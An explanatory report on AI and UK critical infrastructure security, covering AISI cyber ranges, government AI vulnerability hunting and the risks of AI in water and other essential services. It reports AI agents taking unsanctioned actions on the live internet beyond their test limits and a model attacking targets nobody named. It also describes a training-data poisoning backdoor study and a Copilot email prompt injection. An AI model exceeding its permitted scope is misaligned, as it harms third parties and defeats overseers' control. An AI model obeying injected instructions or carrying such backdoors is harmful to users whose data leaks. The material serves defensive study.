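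The test was easier than AISI intended, though. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work properly in the simulation. The systems lacked the latest security fixes, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. As in the other tests, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against carrying out cyber attacks.

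Zero Energy also had no security team to notice an alert, work out what it meant and cut off the intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not show that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

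Irregular, a private security company that also helped to build some of AISI's tasks, tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two testers are probably using the word for different levels of protection. If the evasion score is a fair guide, newer models are improving much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection, and an alert security team would be a more useful defence than the ranges suggest.

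For infrastructure, the most important gap is that Zero Energy is an office network, and AISI does not appear to have published results from an industrial range with defences. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger barriers between sections of the network, and some runs will start from outside it. Those runs should help to show whether a model can break into the network on its own, which the published range results do not show.

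Defenders may have only a few months before such abilities spread. Haigh estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, and expected open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so that lag would end between January and March. These dates are only a calculation, and they assume that open models can repeat a jump that surprised the people who built the test.

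### How AISI changed its own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The *Incident Report* counted such actions in 10 of 122 runs and said the investigation had found no resulting harm. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its researchers admitted that they had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. They now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and they are building finer controls over what an agent on a range can reach. They are also introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions beyond what a test allows. The July alert came from general security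 monitoring, which detected the traffic only afterwards.

Some of the agents had also received faulty instructions, which made the task seem impossible to solve within its limits. AISI is adding checks that a model can complete each task by the intended route. But agents in some other runs had everything they needed and still went beyond the limits. AISI now advises testers to assume that a capable model may do this and to limit the possible damage in advance. It is also searching the records of older tests for similar behaviour, and planned an independent review by METR.

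CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported that Irregular had a similar incident the day after AISI's discovery, when a setup error gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and when a test should stop.

In September, AISI published a test, run entirely in simulation, of whether a model will attack targets that nobody asked it to attack. GPT-6 Astra attacked such targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An operator that gives an agent access to its systems needs to know about this tendency as well as the abilities that the ranges measure.

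AISI ran the Zero Energy range without internet access. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test. Running the test offline makes it safer but probably less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The models might have solved the range faster with a connection.

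## How weaknesses in infrastructure are found and fixed

The NCSC managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave these figures on 17 June in a lecture at the defence think tank RUSI. Computer Weekly reported that the 200 incidents happened in five months, but Newswav's *UK infrastructure being targeted by hostile states, GCHQ cyber chief warns* quotes Horne as saying "Between June last year and this May".

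The total covers some suppliers as well as operators, because Horne included what he called CNI's "supporting ecosystem". The total is also a poor measure of damage, since a state that breaks into a power company may prefer to stay hidden. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported his warning that adversaries are already gaining footholds they could use to cause mass disruption during a conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign inside American infrastructure.

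According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC thinks attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across CNI. These are flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed, in old equipment and software that organisations still depend on. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the assessment as "highly likely". British intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 75% and "highly likely" for 80% to 90%.

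The NCSC's annual review covers a slightly later period, the year to the end of August 2026. In that year the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and had to help with 337 of them, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited public-facing software, exploited a remote service, sent a deceptive message or misused a valid account.

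The trend in serious incidents is less clear. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in that year, down from 204 in its previous review. But according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), Horne had described a fairly steady rate of four a week in April 2026, which would be about 200 a year. The NCSC may have changed how it grades incidents, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the threat has eased.

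### Listing the equipment

An operator has to know which controllers it owns before it can fix them. A useful inventory for a water company would list the make, model and software version of every device, and which other devices can connect to it. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, engineers can use the inventory to check whether they have the affected model and whether an outsider could reach it.

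How much a flaw in a device matters often depends on whether an outsider can reach the device. Jay Gazlay, who leads vulnerability management at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in October that "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", as MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported. He urged government agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. He also wanted suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Without this list, a customer may not know that the product contains a flawed component.

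An inventory doesn't reveal undiscovered flaws, and it goes out of date whenever somebody replaces a device without recording the change. Industrial sites also struggle to find people who can compile one. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that very few people have deep expertise in both IT and operational technology.

### Scanning from outside

A scanning program sends messages to an organisation's internet addresses and examines the replies for signs of outdated software or wrong settings. It needs no access to the organisation's network, so one team can check thousands of organisations. The UK government's vulnerability monitoring service scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. DIGIT reported that it was dealing with about 400 confirmed vulnerabilities a month.

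In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, credited this service with helping to cut the time taken to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A note in the UK government's *Government cuts cyber attack fix times by 84%* defines this as the time between the service's alert to an organisation and the organisation's fix. The figure therefore excludes the time before anyone spots the weakness. Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%* reported that some weaknesses in government domain records could previously go undetected for nearly two months.

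A fall from 50 days to eight is a cut of 84%, which matches the figure DIGIT gave for domain-related weaknesses alone. Domain records direct anyone who types a web address to the right computer, and an attacker who exploits a faulty record can send visitors to a fake site. The repair may be as simple as correcting one entry. For other weaknesses, the median repair time fell from 53 days to 32, a cut of 40%. These times are probably a better guide to how long public bodies take to update their software. Neither figure covers private water companies or the controllers inside their treatment works.

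Scans from outside an organisation miss whatever its outer defences hide, including links between its office computers and its controllers. They also can't show whether an attacker has stolen an engineer's password. The NCSC's Early Warning service partly fills this gap by alerting organisations to signs of an attack. In the year to August 2026, it notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins.

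### Assessments and simulated attacks

The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework sets out what an operator should achieve in managing risk, keeping attackers out, detecting them and limiting the damage they do. Assessors judge how far the operator has achieved each result. They might find that nobody at a water company reads security alerts at night, or that a supplier's engineers all share one password.

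This method relies heavily on documents and interviews, so it can miss problems that managers don't know about. A company may have a sound rule on remote access but also have a forgotten old modem that breaks it. Some operators may also care more about getting a good grade than about good security. Horne made a related complaint in his lecture, saying that boards often treat cyber security as a risk they can reduce to a tolerable level, although their opponents keep adapting.

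An operator can test its defences more directly by hiring specialists to attack it. In November 2026, later than planned, the NCSC launched its Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, which gives operators and public bodies a list of approved testers. When the NCSC announced the scheme at its Manchester conference in 2025, Rowe reported in *Cyber Resilience Test, Simulation schemes* that it planned to launch in early summer. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC planned to start with a "minimum viable product", or basic first version.

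ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme* described how an exercise works:

1. The operator and the testers agree the terms, including any effects on the business that the testers must avoid.
2. The testers register the exercise with the NCSC.
3. They attack, which may involve researching the target, writing new attack code or combining a physical break-in with a digital one. The operator can pause or stop them at any time.
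4. They close any security holes that they made or discovered, and write a report to guide further repairs.

The testers must work from the UK, and they must also keep their attack computers there wherever reasonably possible.

A simulated attack can show whether several small weaknesses together would let an intruder in, and whether staff would notice. But testers may need only one route, and closing it could leave others open. Andrew Costis of AttackIQ, a security testing company, said operators should repeat the attack after each repair and update their tests as their systems change.

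Safety limits make security tests less informative about the most serious harm. A responsible tester wouldn't change the chlorine dose in a town's water supply to check whether staff would notice. The team could stop after reaching the control network, or carry out the last step on a replica, but the operator would then have to estimate how its staff and equipment would cope with a real attack.

### Using AI to search government code

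In 2026 the UK government started using frontier models to look for flaws in its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran weekly hackathons at which teams from government departments searched for weaknesses with help from AISI and the NCSC. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports the first month's results.

The teams searched only code that the government had already published. Departments check code carefully before publishing it, so sending it to an AI company required little extra review. The teams also chose published code because attackers can read it.

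GC3 let each team build its own system. One used six AI agents in sequence, each checking and challenging the previous one's work, and a person then reviewed the findings. Another ran ordinary scanning tools, then had AI models investigate the results, including whether an attacker could combine several small flaws. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions called Claude Skills. GC3 did not list the models the teams used, but the use of Claude Skills suggests that at least one team used Anthropic's.

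The teams made 407 findings across nine government organisations and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That leaves out staff time, which may well have cost more. Some of the weaknesses were already known, and other protections made them harmless. The most serious could have let attackers bypass a login, see private data or run their own code on a government service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

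GC3's account of that month doesn't give a false-positive rate or the share of all findings that departments fixed. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the hackathons had found more than 400 flaws and that the government had patched them. GC3 itself claimed less, saying that departments had prioritised the critical and high-risk issues that an attacker could exploit.

One critical flaw affected a code repository behind an important government digital service. Whenever somebody posted a specially formatted comment on a proposed change, the repository ran an automated process that copied text from the comment into a command. An outsider could have put code in the comment, and the government's system would have run it. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered proposed changes but not comments. An attacker could have stolen secret access tokens and perhaps tampered with the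 service's code.

The 407 documented findings come from the hackathons' first month. They should not be added to the Cabinet Office's October total of more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, which combined two pilots. By the beginning of December, that total had grown to more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026).

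GC3 concluded that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of model. Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, so teams needed to choose their targets carefully and filter out doubtful results. The next phase of GC3's work will include code that the government has not published. That would be a closer test of what AI could do for infrastructure, where manufacturers often keep their code secret even from the operators who buy their equipment.

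### An exercise on AISI's own systems

AISI's staff spent two weeks using AI to attack their own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which has the same defences as the live platform but no real users or data. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal passwords and similar credentials.

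The staff compared three methods. In the simplest, a model read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. This produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but many were exaggerated or described flaws that nobody could exploit. The method took the least effort to set up but used the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could pick out the real flaws.

The other two methods were more reliable. In one, AISI's staff set an agent to probe the platform by itself, and in the other, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The attack needed five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI has since fixed the underlying mistake.

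The exercise also tested whether AISI would notice such an attack. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. A water company with only the basic system might not notice a similar intruder in its office network.

AISI found that every model it tried produced something worth fixing, but one model's report is not enough to call a system safe. Echo, a software security firm, gave the same open-source code to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reported that only one of the potential flaws was flagged by all three. Echo ran each model only once, and the code's maintainers had not confirmed the flaws, so the true overlap could be higher. Even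 so, an attacker using a different model could well find a flaw that the defender's model missed.

### What happens after a flaw becomes public

In October 2026, organisations rushed to install fixes for several newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. ITPro reported that CISA was soon urging US federal agencies to do the same because exploits had appeared. James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance said the flaws had put IT leaders under mounting pressure, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

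Someone who finds a flaw in software such as PHP normally reports it privately to the developers, which gives them time to write a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Once the developers publish the fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was, and AI can make this much faster. An organisation that has not installed the fix is therefore in more danger after it is published than before.

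A water company in this position would need to find out quickly where it used PHP. Its customer website might be an obvious place, but PHP could also be inside a product bought from a supplier. If the company couldn't install the fix that day, it could take the website offline. Customers would lose online billing for a while, but the treatment works would keep running. Engineers would then install the fix, check that the site still worked and look for signs of an earlier break-in, since the fix wouldn't remove an intruder who was already there.

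The same precaution is much harder to take with a chlorine controller, because switching it off may mean stopping the water supply or adding chlorine by hand.

### Why operational technology takes longer to fix

A controller may remain in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it, and then nobody will write a fix when a flaw appears. Some older devices also lack the memory or processing power for modern security software. The operator may have to replace the device, and perhaps other equipment that works only with it.

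When a fix exists, the operator has to make sure that it won't disrupt a physical process. A controller that restarts at the wrong moment could damage a pump, so a faulty update can do more harm there than on an office computer. In rail signalling or nuclear power, engineers may also have to show regulators that the altered system is still safe. Even then, they may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the fix.

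These delays add up. Suppose that a site shuts down for maintenance every T months and that engineers need L months to test a fix. If flaws become public at random times, the average wait is

L + T/2

If a site shuts down once a year and testing takes three months, the wait for a fix averages nine months and could reach fifteen. These figures are invented, but nine months is far longer than the eight days public bodies take to fix a domain record. It is also longer than the four to six months by which the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks open-weight models trail the leading ones. An attacker might therefore have a free model as capable as the one that found the flaw before the operator has installed the fix.

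The wait is longer when there is no inventory of equipment, because engineers have to find out which sites have the affected controller before they can plan a shutdown. Old technology is also a problem in government. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 estimated that it made up about 28% of the government's technology.

An operator that has to wait can still make the flaw harder to reach. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to check that they can detect and contain an attacker, because new flaws will keep appearing. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, which appears to summarise the same New Zealand guidance despite its headline, adds that organisations should expose fewer OT and legacy systems to the internet. The water company could also restrict its suppliers' remote access, separate the controllers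 from the office network and practise running the works by hand. These measures don't repair the controller, and one forgotten connection can undo much of their benefit.

### Whether AI favours defenders

The NCSC's director of operations saw the latest AI models as a chance for security teams to "get ahead" of threats, according to Witts (2026) in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Defenders can use them to search their own private code and network settings, which most outsiders can't see. Software makers can also look for flaws before they sell a product, when repairs are cheapest.

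The number of flaws AI has found supports this optimism. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave organisations that protect important software access to its Mythos models. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic, which surveyed only some partners and believes the true number is much higher. The company has since opened a less restricted tier for a few organisations with permission to test power grids, flight systems and payments between banks.

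Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public register of flaws in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that he counted 5,276 valid, distinct vulnerabilities, of which software maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%. The register has far fewer entries than the partners' total, so large companies may have a better record with their own products.

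False alarms take up time that maintainers need for repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34 of them. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Anthropic has acknowledged that it lacks the staff to check everything its models find.

The evidence suggests that AI helps defenders most when they can change their software quickly. A department that publishes and maintains its own code can search it for flaws one week and fix them the next. A water company may learn about ten more flaws in a controller that it can't update until next summer, while an attacker needs only one of them. The company may benefit more from finding a forgotten remote connection that it can close that afternoon.

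AISI's five-step attack suggests that a better use of AI in such places is to find attack routes. An attacker who must complete five steps fails if the defender blocks any one of them and leaves no way round it. If a model found a route from a water company's email system to its pumps, the company could block a step in the office network and leave the old controller unchanged until the next shutdown. Engineers would still need to look for other routes, and would be wise to run the search on a replica or under close supervision so that the model could not affect a live pump.

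### What works now and what is still a plan

The October 2026 Budget gave the NCSC £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre and put £60 million into the first phase of the Cyber Shield programme. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported the combined sum. This funding does not mean that the centre or the programme is ready to protect a water company.

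| Programme | Purpose | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability monitoring service | Scans public bodies from outside and alerts them to weaknesses | Working |
| AI search of government systems | Finds flaws in code and other systems | Pilots with results; expansion announced |
| Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme | Matches organisations with approved testers | Launched in November |
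| NERV Centre | Will look for weaknesses across CNI and the wider economy | Funding announced |
| Cyber Shield | Will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses and respond to attacks | First phase funded |

According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NERV Centre is meant to identify vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and across the economy. Unlike a single operator or department, it could notice that a hospital, a port and a power company all use the same faulty remote-access product. To find shared equipment behind operators' outer defences, it would need inventories from the operators, many of whom would first have to compile them.

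The NCSC and DCMS run Cyber Shield, a five-year programme. The NCSC will provide a central platform and data, and private companies will build the defensive tools. The first phase includes a £25 million fund for AI and cyber security projects. Officials will explore a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies could try new tools under adapted rules.

The NCSC intends to start with AI that finds vulnerabilities and threats, then move on to automatic repair. Later, agents would share information between organisations and contain attacks, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The plan includes automated scanning of internet addresses used by critical UK services and rapid nationwide blocking of malicious sites. The government already scans public bodies from outside, so scanning looks easier to deliver than automatic repair.

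In *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Galbraith (2026) argued that both programmes will depend on execution as well as technology. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest part of Cyber Shield to be persuading government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share information that others can trust and act on. Mackay pointed out that nobody yet knows when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight.

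Under the NCSC's plan, each organisation would keep control of the agents working on its network, so the agents would need to be reliable enough for organisations to let them make significant changes to live systems. The NCSC lists achieving this reliability among the problems it still has to solve. A hospital might accept an agent that blocks a malicious website, but the manager of a water treatment works would need much stronger evidence before letting an agent install a fix on the controller that sets the chlorine dose.

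## Risks from AI used inside essential services

A water company may already use AI to predict which pump will break next, though it may not trust an AI agent to repair its controllers. Engineers have used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, in critical infrastructure for many years. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and the agents built on them are much newer there. All of these systems can make mistakes even when no one attacks them, and they give attackers something new to tamper with.

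### What operators use AI for

Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Water companies use it to find leaks, and railways use it to spot defects in images of the track. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on scans and to draft doctors' notes. Banks use it to score payments for fraud, and their systems often block a suspicious payment before anyone looks at it.

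Some of the clearest regulatory figures on AI use come from finance. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 75% of surveyed firms already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

Companies' annual reports give rougher evidence for the other sectors. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. Of the reports published in 2025, 45.2% described the company's own use of AI, up from 13.8% in 2020. The table gives the share that mentioned AI at all and the share that mentioned it as a risk.

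| Sector | Reports in 2025 | Mention AI | Mention AI as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 140 | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Water | 17 | 64.7% | 47.1% |
| Transport | 67 | 73.1% | 38.8% |
| Health | 100 | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| Finance | 657 | 74.7% | 47.0% |

Only 21% of energy reports described using AI. Energy companies may use AI less, or just write about it less. The water figures come from 17 reports, too few for a firm conclusion. Many of the finance companies are investment funds that run no service. NHS trusts don't appear because they are not listed companies.

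The 45.2% figure may also be too high. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 57% of the passages the model had labelled as AI use described it. But their search missed companies that wrote about "intelligent systems" without mentioning AI.

Security teams use AI too. Computer Weekly reported on a survey, commissioned by the security company Bridewell, of 600 cyber security staff at organisations that provide CNI. The survey found that 36% of the organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents and 35% used it to help search for hidden intruders.

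### Advice and direct control

The harm a wrong AI output can do depends largely on whether a person has to act on it first. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the NCSC, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the physical equipment. The last column of the table below applies this scheme to a water works.

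| Where the AI runs | Typical use | What a mistake could do at a water works |
|---|---|---|
| Business computers | Improving office processes, analysing exported data | Give a manager a false account of the works |
| Systems that oversee the whole site | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance | Send engineers to the wrong pump |
| Systems that oversee one process | Warning staff about unusual readings | Raise a false alarm or miss a fault |
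| Controllers beside the equipment | Spotting faults, balancing loads, keeping equipment in a safe state | Change how a pump runs before anyone notices |

Language models usually run on the business computers, and smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment. This separation is sensible because language models are less predictable and can invent plausible facts. It fails if someone gives an AI agent on the business network a password for the control network.

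An AI that only gives advice can also end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. If staff approve 50 recommendations a shift and never reject one, the AI is effectively running the process. Automated incident response needs similar care because the AI acts directly. If it disconnects a suspicious office computer, it may cut off engineers who were using that computer to monitor the plant.

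### Conditions missing from the training data

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI system that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system had learned from patients treated before the pandemic. Covid-19 changed who came to the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the system began raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

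The patterns the software had learned no longer held because the patients had changed. Nobody had altered the software or attacked it. A waterworks could face the same problem after a storm, or more gradually if a new farm upstream altered the river or engineers replaced a pump. Gradual changes are harder to notice because no single day looks strange. Staff can look for them by comparing the AI's predictions with later measurements and investigating when the errors grow.

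Rare events are the hardest to prepare an AI for. A water treatment works with ten years of records might have data from only two severe floods. An AI trained on those records would have the least data on the conditions where a wrong chemical dose could do the most harm. Another ten years of data from ordinary days would not help much.

### Tampered data

A false sensor reading affects an AI system's next output, while poisoned training data can plant a fault that stays hidden for months.

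In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute ran a large experiment to find out how many malicious documents an attacker would need to poison a model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

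The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each malicious document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data, and trained 72 models in all. They wanted each model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor.

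With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The malicious documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, their share of the data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to control 0.1% of the same data, but could write 250 in an afternoon with a simple program.

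The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to make the trigger work. This result may matter more to operators, who are far more likely to fine-tune a bought model than to train one from scratch.

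The study doesn't show that anyone could take over a water works this way, and the researchers say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Producing gibberish is a narrow behaviour, and they didn't test whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking a harmful action in particular circumstances, would need more documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive the safety training that companies give models before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor.

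The result also applies to language models that learn from text, much of it from the public web. A system that recommends a chlorine dose would probably learn from the water company's own sensor records. An attacker would need access to those records, and 250 false readings might not be enough. Still, the company shouldn't assume that a few bad entries are harmless in a huge archive. It could keep a protected copy of the records and check new data against a second sensor before retraining the system.

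### Agents misled by what they read

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that allowed prompt injection by email. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could follow those instructions and send internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

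Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but models don't do so reliably enough. AISI helped run a public competition with the company Gray Swan to test agents' defences, and counted 62,000 vulnerabilities across several sectors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), the paper on the competition, puts the number of attempts at 1.8 million, so roughly 3% succeeded. Such a low success rate offers little protection, because an attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing.

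At a water company, malicious text might reach an AI agent through a supplier's manual or a customer's complaint. An agent that can only summarise the complaint might write a misleading summary, but one that can also open maintenance records and send email could leak a plan of the control network. The surest defence is to limit what the agent can do, since filters will miss some attacks. An agent that reads text from outside the company should have no route to the controllers, even when one would be convenient.

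### Staff who stop checking

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans after seeing suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

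People may also lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a difference in the patients, may explain part of the fall. The fall is still worrying because hospitals depend on those doctors when the AI breaks down.

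Both studies are medical, and a water engineer's job is different. An engineer who accepts a bad recommendation may see the chlorine reading move within the hour and correct it. But staff at an automated treatment works may go months without setting a dose themselves, then have to do so during a flood when the AI has failed. CISA and its partners list overreliance and lost manual skills among the main risks of AI in operational technology. They recommend training, clear procedures and keeping people involved in decisions.

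### Using AI to recommend a chlorine dose

The agencies' guidance covers most of the decisions a company would face if it wanted AI to recommend the chlorine dose, though it doesn't discuss chlorine. The company should first ask whether it needs AI. A conventional controller can raise the dose as the flow increases and correct it when the chlorine reading drifts. AI might do better by anticipating how much chlorine the muddy water from a storm will use up. If AI can't outperform the conventional controller on records of past storms, the company has no good reason to accept the extra complexity.

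The agencies want operators to test AI away from live equipment first, and then on increasingly realistic copies of that equipment. After that, the company could run the system at the working plant for a year without acting on its recommendations, while staff compared each one with the dose they had chosen.

**Limits on authority.** The control network should send data to the AI without giving it lasting access to the network. The AI would receive copies of the flow, cloudiness and chlorine readings but could not change any settings. Software could also reject any recommendation outside a permitted range. A range that suits normal weather could block the right dose in a flood, so staff must be able to set a different dose themselves.

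The company should use a predictive model for this job rather than a language model. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. A language model could still help staff search the manuals.

**Human approval.** The AI would propose a target, a member of staff would approve it, and the conventional controller would make the minute-by-minute adjustments. Staff could not approve every movement of a pump, and some AI systems are too slow to make those adjustments. Approval is useful only if the person can check the recommendation against other evidence. The agencies suggest training staff to use other sensors and their own senses. An operator might test a water sample by hand before a large change.

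The mammography experiment suggests a further precaution, which is that staff on some shifts could write down the dose they would choose before they see the AI's answer. A large difference would prompt a discussion, and the exercise would keep staff in practice. The system should also log its recommendations under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from human decisions.

**Independent safety equipment.** A tired operator may approve a bad chlorine dose. The agencies recommend safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors but do not ask for completely separate safety equipment. The company should install it anyway. A second chlorine sensor with its own simple controller could stop the dosing pump if the chlorine level rose too high and stop water leaving the works if it fell too low. This equipment would need its own sensor because a false reading from a shared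 one would affect both systems, and it should have no network connection to the AI.

The company has to decide in advance when it will stop using the AI. It might return to the conventional controller whenever the AI's predictions miss the measured chlorine level by a set amount three times in a day. If the controller failed too, staff would dose by hand, which they could practise by running the works that way for one shift a month. The agencies advise operators negotiating a supplier contract to insist on being able to switch off AI features, to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and to require the supplier to tell them if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice.

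The guidance is voluntary, so the company can ignore it. It also can't simply buy a certified product. The agencies warn that existing international AI standards mostly suit office technology, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Until better standards exist, each operator has to make its own case that its system is safe, and a small water company may not employ anyone able to do this.

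### What AISI has published about critical sectors

AISI has published little about how AI performs inside essential services. In July 2025, AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* named four priorities for its Societal Resilience team. Two concern infrastructure: overreliance on AI to manage energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications, and instability in financial markets as AI agents make more of the decisions.

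The team plans to track AI use, including uses that managers have not approved, and it also pays for outside research through a Challenge Fund. According to techUK, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that organisations had begun to use agents in high-stakes sectors such as finance. But AISI does not appear to have published measurements of how often AI fails at British power stations, water works or hospitals.

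The team also sponsored the study of annual reports, which found that companies admitted almost no harm. The language model flagged passages about AI-caused harm in seven of the 9,821 reports. Whittaker reported this figure in *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?* when the data first came out. Jaworski and Sutton later read the passages and decided that only four of the reports described real incidents.

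The four reports in more than five years may understate how often AI goes wrong, because companies write annual reports for shareholders and a frank account of a failure could invite a lawsuit. Companies are also vague about risks. In 2025, 41.2% of annual reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% explained how it could cause harm and gave concrete details of what the company was doing about it.

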